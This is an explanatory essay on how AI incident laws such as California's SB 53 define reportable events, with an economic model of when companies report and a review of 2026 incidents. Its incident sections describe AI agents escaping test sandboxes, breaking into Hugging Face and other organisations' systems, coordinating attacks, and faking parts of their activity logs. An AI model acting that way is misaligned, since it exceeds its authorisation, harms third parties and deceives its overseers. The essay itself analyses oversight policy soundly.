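# How legal definitions of AI incidents cause too much or too little reporting

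## What a statutory incident definition does, and what the AI laws say

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build artificial intelligence to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with it. California passed the first such American law for the most advanced models in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union's AI Act also requires reporting. Each law contains a statutory incident definition, which sets the events a company must report. If the definition is narrow, the authority can receive almost no reports while dangerous things are happening, even though every company is obeying the law. A vague definition can lead companies that fear a fine to report many doubtful cases, or let a company conclude that its own case does not count.

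### Why governments want the reports

The case for a legal duty to report incidents starts from the fact that AI companies know more about their models than regulators do. A company that trains a large model runs it before anyone else does, keeps the logs and sees the test results, while a regulator sees mostly what the company chooses to publish. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe "a major knowledge gap" between companies and governments, and argue that mandatory reports help close it because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events voluntarily. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for legislators, makes the same point. It quotes the state's expert working group, which wrote that AI laboratories have "the most holistic information about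 their models' capabilities and risks" and drew a parallel with the tobacco industry's long concealment of what it knew about lung cancer.

Governor Gavin Newsom had convened that group after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended adverse event reporting, in which regulators collect reports of harm from products already in use. The group argued mainly that such a system can reveal sources of risk that nobody predicted, because regulators do not have to specify the harms in advance. The reports also give regulators data for their own risk assessments, and companies incur reporting costs only when an event occurs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds that reporting gives developers an incentive to adopt stronger safety practices.

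This argument is somewhat hard to reconcile with any law that carries a fine. A voluntary scheme can invite reports of anything odd, but a mandatory one has to tell companies beforehand which events count, so its drafters must specify at least some of the harms. They are least able to describe unforeseen events, which the working group particularly hoped to catch.

### The parts of a definition

A reporting duty has six parts that matter here. The definition usually specifies the type of event, the harm or risk, and the causal link. Neighbouring clauses usually specify what the company must know, the deadline and the penalty. These are included here because they affect how a company reads the definition.

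A definition's subject matter is the type of event it covers, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The definition also states the harm or risk that must accompany the event. Many definitions list alternative categories, called limbs, and an event that meets any one of them is reportable. A harm-based limb applies only once a stated harm, such as an injury, has happened, while a risk-based limb can apply without any harm because the event reveals or increases a danger.

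Drafters describe the causal link between the event and the harm with phrases such as "results in", "causing" or "materially contribute to", which differ in meaning. A company can accept that its model misbehaved and that somebody was injured, but still dispute that the misbehaviour caused the injury.

When the reporting period starts may also depend on what the company knows. It may start only when the company knows that an incident has occurred, or earlier, when it has good reason to believe so. A short deadline forces the company to decide on little information whether to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that the number of people harmed may be hard to assess at the time of reporting, and suggests that forms could leave such details optional or let companies supply them later. That works when the number is only a detail in the report, but it helps less when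 the number is the threshold for reporting, because the company then needs it to know whether it has to report at all.

Last is the penalty, where the questions are how large it is and which companies are exposed to it.

### The four limbs of a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires reporting of any "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four kinds of event.

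1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or modifies or exfiltrates them, and somebody dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and harm follows from it.
3. A "loss of control" over a frontier model causes a death or a bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to bring it out, and only if the way it happens shows that catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

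They are easier to keep apart by name, as the weight-theft limb, the catastrophe limb, the loss-of-control limb and the deception limb.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already publicly accessible in similar form from other sources, lawful activity of the federal government,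 and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property loss.

Three of the act's four limbs require a company to report incidents that fall short of mass casualties, although the act's most memorable figures are 50 people and $1 billion. Under the weight-theft and loss-of-control limbs, one death or bodily injury is enough. The drafters did not write "serious" before "bodily injury" in these two limbs, although they wrote "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk. If a developer lost control of a model, and the model then interfered with hospital equipment so that one patient broke a wrist, the developer would on a plain reading have to report the incident.

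Only the catastrophe limb has a very high threshold. The harm must actually occur, at the stated scale and by one of the listed routes, so an autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody would not qualify.

The deception limb does not require harm to anyone, but the model's behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased risk of a mass-casualty event. The act does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", which another limb depends on, and it gives no measure of "materially increased".

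The bill covered more incidents until its last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of changes made to answer opponents includes one that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, and another that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary published after the signing, traces the words "death or bodily injury" in the weight-theft and loss-of-control categories to those amendments. Before them, a developer would apparently have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if it hurt nobody.

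Two summaries of the act misstate what it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) omits the deception limb, so a reader would conclude that nothing is reportable until someone is hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists all four limbs but adds major property damage to the loss-of-control limb, which in the statute covers only death or bodily injury. It also presents the 50-person or $1 billion threshold as an alternative to the listed kinds of model conduct, when the statute requires both.

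SB 53 can cause some confusion because its whistleblower chapter contains a second definition of "critical safety incident". Unlike the reporting definition, this one covers theft of model weights that results in property damage. It helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but does not widen what a company must report.

### Deadlines, penalties and dates in force

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a more risk-based definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's law, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats the four parts of California's definition word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's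 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The three states differ in the clauses around the definition.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
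| Recipient of the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
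| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

SB 53 names no start date, so it took effect under California's default rule for new statutes. It is the only one of the three laws in force as of early December 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the codified version of New York's reporting clause, confirms the clause's start date and deadlines. In Illinois, the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028, but the incident reporting clause takes effect with the rest of the act.

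When the reporting period starts may matter as much as whether it lasts 15 days or 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. That reading is plausible but not certain, because the statute says "discovering" and doesn't define it. But in New York and Illinois, a developer cannot wait for its investigation to finish if the facts it already has support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

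The 24-hour rule covers fewer dangers that have not yet hurt anyone than it appears to, because it applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. The event must therefore first meet one of the four limbs of that definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of a developer that detects its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. If nobody has used the weapon yet, nobody has suffered harm, and it is hard to see which limb the event would meet unless the model also deceived its developer.

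All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties under these clauses for failing to do so. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The report is short. California's and New York's forms have to cover the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Illinois requires the developer to supply the date, the description and the reasons. A company therefore has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition before it can complete the report. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will see only anonymized summaries, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

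California's definition of "critical safety incident" will take some effort to change. The Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to that one. New York and Illinois ask for annual reports that recommend changes to any part of their acts, and New York's office may also make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

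The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", with a longer list of harms. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must report these incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report them to the EU AI Office.

### Why an authority may receive too few reports, or too many

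People use "under-reporting" for three situations that call for different remedies.

One problem is a coverage gap, where the definition leaves out an event that a regulator would want to know about. For example, if a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed, the developer can lawfully leave the theft unreported, because the part of the definition that covers weight theft requires death or bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena think the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, may fall into a gap of this sort. Getting a report in such a case would take a change to the definition, not tougher enforcement, because the developer has not violated the law.

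Under-reporting in the strict sense is a breach of the duty to report. For example, a developer might lose control of a model, learn that a person was injured as a result, and not file a report within the 15 days. The definition covers this incident, so enforcement depends on the Attorney General finding out and suing.

An event can also meet the definition without the developer learning of it. For example, a customer might run an AI agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks with some independence, on its own systems. The agent could escape the customer's control and injure a worker, and the company that trained the model might never hear about it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the downstream effects of agents could be invisible to the companies that monitor them. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that never discovers the incident has not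 missed it. SB 53 does require large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach "identifying and responding to" critical safety incidents. It also lets members of the public file reports, though the Office of Emergency Services may choose whether to read them. Better monitoring and more reports from people outside the company would both help with such events.

To the authority, these situations look the same as each other and as a year in which nothing went wrong. If California's first annual summary shows no critical safety incidents, readers will not be able to tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

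Over-reporting, the opposite error, means submitting events that the definition does not cover, or reports that are of no use to the regulator. A developer that notified the Office of Emergency Services every time a user coaxed a rude answer out of a chatbot would be over-reporting. This would create work for the state as well as the developer, because the office must review every report that a developer submits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats filters against large numbers of spurious reports as a basic component of any reporting system. One statute can produce both errors. A developer might lawfully not report stolen weights and, in the same month, file a doubtful report under the deception limb because its lawyers could not agree on what "materially increased" means.

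## How a company weighs reporting against silence

A developer that cannot tell whether an event meets the definition still has to report it or stay silent. Much of that decision comes down to comparing expected costs. Silence leads to a fine only if the authority learns of the event anyway and a court then rules that the company should have reported it. A report costs the company something whether or not the law required it. On this simple view, a company reports when

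d × q × F > C

where

- d is the chance that the authority discovers the silence
- q is the chance that a court then holds the event reportable
- F is the penalty
- C is the cost of reporting, including publicity, lawsuits and officials' follow-up questions

*An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation* (Nieuwesteeg and Faure, 2018) applies nearly the same test to the European rule that organisations must notify authorities when personal data leaks. In that version, an organisation has reason to report only if the fine multiplied by the likelihood of detection exceeds the cost of disclosure. Adding q to the test separates the effect of a law's wording from the effect of its enforcement.

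Dividing both sides by d × F gives a cut-off, so the company reports if q is greater than C / (d × F). The definition mainly affects q. Clear wording puts q close to 1 for events inside the definition and close to 0 for events outside it. Vague wording leaves q somewhere in between for many events, and whether the company reports them then depends on C, d and F.

Suppose d is 0.3, the penalty is $1 million and a report costs $100,000. A company that stays silent about a clearly covered event can expect to lose $300,000, so its cut-off is one third. If the penalty is $10 million, the maximum in SB 53 until legislators cut it, the cut-off falls to one thirtieth. If the penalty is $1 million but a report costs $400,000, the cut-off is above 1, which no probability can exceed, so reporting never pays, even when the definition plainly covers the event.

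| Penalty | Cost of a report | Cut-off for q | Clearly covered event (q = 0.95) | Doubtful event (q = 0.5) | Probably not covered (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | 0.33 | Report | Report | Silence |
| $10 million | $100,000 | 0.03 | Report | Report | Report |
| $1 million | $400,000 | 1.33 | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| $10 million | $400,000 | 0.13 | Report | Report | Silence |

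These figures are illustrative, but they show how the same vague wording can cause too much or too little reporting. Two companies could agree that a court would be equally likely to rule either way on a clause, yet only one might report because the other has more to lose from publicity. If the penalty were $10 million and reports were cheap, a company would report even an event that its lawyers think is 95% likely to fall outside the law.

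Redrafting the definition would not help with the company that never reports, because q is already at its maximum. The penalty or the chance of discovery would have to rise, or the cost of reporting would have to fall. For example, New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation would lower that company's cut-off to 0.44. For smaller frontier developers F is zero, so in the model they have no financial reason to report.

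### Uncertain standards in economic theory

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the classic account of how people behave when they do not know exactly what a law requires. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), contains the mathematics and uses the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields.

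The railway profits from taking more risk, x, which imposes an expected loss L(x) on its neighbours. It does not know how much risk a court will tolerate. It knows only the probability p(x) that a court will find its level of risk excessive and make it pay for the loss. At x*, the level of risk that is best for society, the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − p(x*)] × L′(x*) − p′(x*) × L(x*)

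where the prime marks show how fast each quantity rises with x. If the result is positive, the railway takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the railway is more cautious than society would want. The expression before the minus sign reflects the chance that the railway escapes liability and its neighbours bear the extra loss. The expression after it reflects the fact that extra risk makes the railway more likely to have to pay for the whole loss. Calfee and Craswell show that companies can overcomply even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. The incentive to overcomply disappears if an offender pays only for the harm above what the law allows.

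Calfee and Craswell assume that companies maximise profit, are neutral about risk, and choose from a continuous range of behaviour. Reporting a single event, however, is a yes-or-no choice, so a company cannot reduce its exposure by reporting slightly more. For a choice between two options with a fixed fine, Calfee and Craswell confirm the older rule that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment, which here is d × q. If silence about an event does $1 million of harm and d is 0.3, the right fine is about $3.3 million when the event is clearly covered and about $6.7 million when q is one half, so no single fixed fine suits both cases. A company does face a continuous choice when it writes its internal policy, because it must decide how doubtful an event has to be before staff can leave it unreported.

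The assumption about a company's attitude to risk also matters, because reporting brings a sure loss, while staying silent is a gamble. Calfee and Craswell find that dislike of risk strengthens the incentive to do more than the law requires, which here would mean more reports. Nieuwesteeg and Faure point out that people tend to take risks when facing losses, which would mean fewer. They also observe that the fine falls on the organisation and not on the people who concealed the breach, so the person deciding may not weigh it as assumed in the model.

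Uncertainty also costs companies money. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a company may comply slightly more or slightly less when uncertainty grows, but gains little from the adjustment, while the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval directly reduces its profit. They use this to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. The late amendments to SB 53 are weak evidence for this, because the added harm requirement both made the definition clearer and reduced what companies had to report, and the bill's opponents may have wanted either.

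*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content courts settle afterwards. In SB 53, "more than 50 people" works as a rule and "materially increased" works as a standard. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply, so a rule is worth the extra work when the same kind of conduct comes up often. Serious AI incidents are rare and varied, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard over a more precise definition.

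But that reasoning assumes that somebody eventually decides what the standard means. A California court would interpret "materially increased" only if the Attorney General learned of an unreported event and sued. Reports are confidential, so companies also learn very little from each other's filings. The phrase could stay vague for years, leaving q near the middle for many events. Kaplow also treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. The deception limb shows why, because it contains several conditions but leaves a court to settle what most of them mean.

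### How silence comes to light

A 30% chance of discovery would be very high for an authority that relied on random audits. Nieuwesteeg and Faure calculate that the Dutch data protection authority would have needed 1,320 staff, at a cost of about €132 million a year, to achieve a 10% chance of detection across the country's 132,000 organisations. In 2017 it had 72.5 full-time-equivalent staff. They estimate that using a quarter of that capacity for audits would give a chance of detection of about 0.27%, but this figure is the share of organisations the authority could audit. They also assume that an audit finds only half of all breaches, so the chance of detection should be nearer 0.14%. At that rate, a €10 million fine has an expected value of about €14,000.

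Frontier AI developers are much easier to watch because there are few of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) named only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026. But California's officials have limited means of looking inside these companies. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Whether an unreported incident is discovered therefore depends largely on victims, journalists, outside researchers and employees.

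The definition therefore has some effect on d as well as on q. An injury leaves a victim who can complain or sue, but evidence that a model deceived its developer may exist only in the developer's logs. Silence about an event that falls under the deception limb would therefore be especially hard to discover.

Employees could make the biggest difference. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Vague wording weakens the protection for reporting a violation, because an employee who is unsure whether an event was reportable will struggle to show that the company's silence was illegal. The protection for reporting a danger does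 not have this problem, and LawAI considers it essential because new AI risks often involve no clear violation of the law. Contractors have neither protection, because legislators removed them from the act.

A company can also avoid the choice by not looking for incidents. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a system in which auditors cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. The authority may punish either, so firms have a reason to invest in detection. Nieuwesteeg and Faure warn that a high fine can instead encourage organisations not to detect breaches. Which effect dominates probably depends on whether the law punishes firms for failing to notice incidents. Because California's deadline runs only from discovery, the penalty for silence gives a developer little reason to look harder. A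 large developer's main reason to do so is its duty to follow its own published framework.

### Reputation and credit for candour

Publicity could easily cost a company more than any fine under these laws. Laube and Böhme cite research in which firms lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $100 billion, that would be $2.1 billion. If a confidential report had a 1-in-7,000 chance of causing such a loss, the expected loss would be $300,000, the same as the expected fine.

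This comparison probably overstates the deterrent, because the incident might become public anyway, and Nieuwesteeg and Faure cite research that found minimal long-term economic effects. But they argue that perceived damage to reputation matters more than actual damage, and perceived damage is what a company considers when it decides whether to report.

California makes reporting less risky for a company by keeping reports out of public records, but the company still cannot be sure who will read them. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security.

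A report may also reveal a different violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to comply with its own safety framework. An honest description of an incident could be the best evidence of that failure. A moderate chance of this additional fine would raise the cost of a report from $100,000 to $400,000, and the company in the example would then stop reporting.

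Reputation can also count against silence, because concealment often looks worse than the incident itself. Nieuwesteeg and Faure expect legal claims to be likelier and larger when a company has deliberately hidden a breach. If R is the extra damage from exposure as a company that kept quiet, the condition becomes

d × (q × F + R) > C

With R at $1 million, the company whose reports cost $400,000 no longer stays silent about everything, and its cut-off returns to one third. A company whose reports cost $100,000 would now report even when q is zero, because 30% of $1 million is more than $100,000. So even if the law stays the same, concern for reputation can correct under-reporting at one company while causing over-reporting at another.

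*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that self-reporting saves enforcement effort, since the authority does not have to detect the people who report themselves, and that it replaces an uncertain sanction with a certain one. This attracts a company only if the certain sanction is no worse than the uncertain one. SB 53's penalty clause offers no explicit discount for coming forward, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A prompt report only avoids the fine for silence. A safe harbour limiting how officials could use the report would reduce what a company loses by reporting. So would practical help, such as the "digital first aid kit" that Nieuwesteeg and Faure propose, which would give each organisation that reports a breach advice tailored to it.

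### No penalty for a needless report

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for wrongly staying silent but not for reporting an incident it didn't have to report. A report containing a materially false statement about catastrophic risk could violate the act, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The act also encourages developers to report incidents involving models too small to count as frontier models.

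A cautious company that files a doubtful case therefore pays only the ordinary cost of reporting. Nieuwesteeg and Faure predict that organisations unsure of the threshold in European data protection law will notify breaches unnecessarily to be "on the safe side". Economists who study banks' reports of suspicious transactions have modelled a similar problem as "crying wolf". However, the imbalance produces defensive reporting only when reports are cheap enough. The company that loses $400,000 from each report bears a heavy cost regardless of the statute.

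Penalising needless reports would also discourage companies from reporting uncertain events. Suppose California charged $100,000 for each needless report. A company facing a $1 million penalty for silence and a $100,000 cost of reporting would then report an event only if q, the chance that it met the definition, was above one half rather than one third. The state would receive fewer needless reports, but it would also miss events with a 40% chance of meeting the definition, some of which could be serious.

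### What the authority receives

Suppose 1,000 unusual events happen at AI companies in a year and 10 of them are serious. Under a broad definition, companies report 9 of the serious events and 297 of the others, so about 3% of the 306 reports the authority receives are about serious events. Under a narrow definition, the authority receives one report of a serious event and never hears about the other nine.

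The broad definition in this example leaves out 70% of the harmless events, but only 3% of the reports matter because harmless events outnumber serious ones by 99 to 1. For half of the reports to matter, the definition would have to let in only nine of the 990 harmless events and still cover nine serious ones.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed event could do. The broad definition brings in 305 more reports and eight more serious events, or about 38 reports for each additional serious event. If an official needed one day to read and check each report, getting through them all would take one person well over a year. That seems a modest amount of work if even one of the eight events threatened many lives.

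The calculation favours the broad definition less if officials stop reading reports carefully. Nieuwesteeg and Faure describe "notification fatigue", in which each additional notice reduces the attention people pay to the others. They mainly mean people whose data has leaked, but officials could tire in the same way. If officials recognised only one in nine of the serious reports, the broad definition would work no better than the narrow one.

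The example also assumes that companies report whatever the definition covers. If every company faced a $1 million penalty, a 30% chance of discovery and a $400,000 cost for each report, and concealment did no added damage to its reputation, the broad definition would produce no reports.

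## Harm thresholds so high that almost nothing is reportable

A company has to decide whether to report an event only if the law might cover it. SB 53 may cover so few events that even a company determined to obey it would have nothing to report.

1. The weight-theft, catastrophe and loss-of-control limbs apply only after harm has occurred, and frontier models very rarely cause the kinds of harm they list.
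2. When such harm does occur, the public usually knows about it already, because victims and journalists talk about it.
3. The duty to report will therefore produce few reports, and they will contain little that the state did not know.

Reportable events are rare mainly because someone has to be physically hurt, and an AI agent that gets out of control is far more likely to damage data, accounts and other people's computers. People often support the claim of rarity by citing the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, but that applies only to the catastrophe part of the definition. A single injury is enough under the parts covering weight theft and loss of control.

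Suppose developers lose control of a model 20 times a year, and one case in 50 injures somebody. The state would then receive, on average, one report every two and a half years under the loss-of-control part of the definition. These numbers are invented, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded at the end of November 2026 that no breakout had clearly met the standard in the state laws.

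### The Hugging Face breach

The hardest case for SB 53 so far is the July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. For an internal test of its models' hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

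Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, according to a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May.

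### What California officials said

On 10 August the committee held a joint hearing with the Assembly's select committee on cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security Division of the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The state knew about it and similar incidents at other companies through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, hearing transcript, 2026).

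This conclusion is easy to follow for the three parts of the definition that require harm. There is no sign that the breach injured anyone, which rules out the parts covering weight theft and loss of control. An autonomous cyberattack can qualify as a catastrophe under the act, but nobody has suggested that Hugging Face lost anything like $1 billion. The deception part doesn't require injury, and it is less clear whether it applied. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to give the committees a legal classification until the company finished its investigation.

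Another reason OpenAI did not have to report, according to KQED, is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation it was running. But that exclusion applies only to the part of the definition that covers deception. If a model escaped from a safety test and injured somebody, the part that covers loss of control could still apply.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She said loss of control under the act required a foreseeable risk to 50 people or of $1 billion in damage, and later listed the same figures to Snow, who did not correct them. Those figures come from the act's definition of catastrophic risk, not loss of control. The mistake could matter if legislators try to lower "the thresholds", as Snow said the Office might recommend. Lowering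 the figure from 50 people to five would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, because the breach appears to have hurt no one.

Bauer-Kahan also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Part of this doubt was whether any company had reached the law's thresholds when it passed. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. That accusation concerns a duty separate from incident reporting. A company that has never reported an incident may still be complying with the incident clause, since it may never have had an incident that the clause covers.

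The breach is therefore best described as falling into a gap in the law's coverage, at least under the harm-based parts of the definition. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed not to require reporting of some cyber incidents at AI companies.

### Whether the public would know anyway

It is plausible that serious harm becomes public, because injuries are hard to hide, but people may not know that an AI model caused it. If an agent interfered with hospital equipment, the hospital would see the equipment fail and the patient's family would know about the injury. Unless somebody traced the failure to the agent, the developer might be the only one able to explain it.

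The Hugging Face breach shows how this can happen even without an injury. Hugging Face found the intrusion and published an account of it, but the public learned of the connection to OpenAI's test only when OpenAI announced it five days later. At the August hearing, Thomas McClellan of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, predicted that it would be very difficult to tell which attacks came from a frontier model.

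Two other witnesses appeared to disagree about the role of AI in such a case, the publicly known recent attacks on about 30 water systems in Minnesota. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that there was no known use of AI in the attacks. Nick Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, discussing the same wave of attacks, cited an industry report that attackers had used frontier models to plan how to do the most damage to industrial control systems.

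A report filed under the harm-based part of a definition could still give the state important information about which model was involved and what it had done. The prediction that there will be few reports is much better supported than the prediction that they will contain nothing new. The more serious weakness is that a duty triggered by an injury gives the state no warning before the injury, and the state may then need to respond to the harm as well as learn from it.

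### The other disclosures of 2026

Companies disclosed several more incidents after July. Snow told the August hearing that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had accessed the production systems of real businesses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two later disclosures by Anthropic, and Fischer and Presta describe cases at OpenAI and Google. The accounts mention no deaths or injuries.

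| Incident | How it came out | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | Reuters linked OpenAI to it | About four months after the incident in May | Mission Local |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a general public inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it | Fischer and Presta |
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | Anthropic searched its test logs after OpenAI's disclosure | Within weeks of that disclosure | CalMatters |
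| Anthropic model files 20 incomplete US visa applications | Anthropic told the government, and disclosed it publicly in October | Two to five months after the applications | Hoefer |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic told the police | Over two months to detect, then a short wait to notify | Hoefer |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google told the public after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment | Nearly two months | Fischer and Presta |

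Anthropic's three break-ins differed from the Hugging Face breach in that its model, Claude, had not escaped from anything, Guru told the hearing. The outside partner running the test had mistakenly left the internet connected, although Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. The organisations it broke into had names very similar to the invented ones in the test. At least one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would have encouraged but not required a report about it, however broad the definition of an incident.

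On 20 July, the day before its statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI had also announced that it had paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In September the company disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

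### Whether voluntary disclosure makes a duty unnecessary

The companies told the public a great deal that no American law clearly required them to reveal. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine it. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than what it would get under SB 53. That seems right about the contents of a report, because the state asks only for a short description and a few other details on its form.

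OpenAI's voluntary disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found three break-ins. If OpenAI had only reported its incident confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic might not have looked, and the break-ins could have remained undiscovered. A reporting duty would produce the same benefit only if the state passed useful warnings to other developers.

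The record on timing and completeness is less encouraging. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach after the victim had gone public. Journalists revealed the German and Google cases. OpenAI later apologised to Australia for waiting until it had finished its internal investigation, and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

A 15-day deadline running from discovery would have roughly halved the delay in the Medicare case, if the definition had covered it. The deadline would have done little about the false police tip, because Anthropic took over two months to notice the tip but seems to have notified the police fairly soon afterwards. Better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline. The deadline also wouldn't have made much difference to the public announcement about Hugging Face, which came five days after the victim's own statement.

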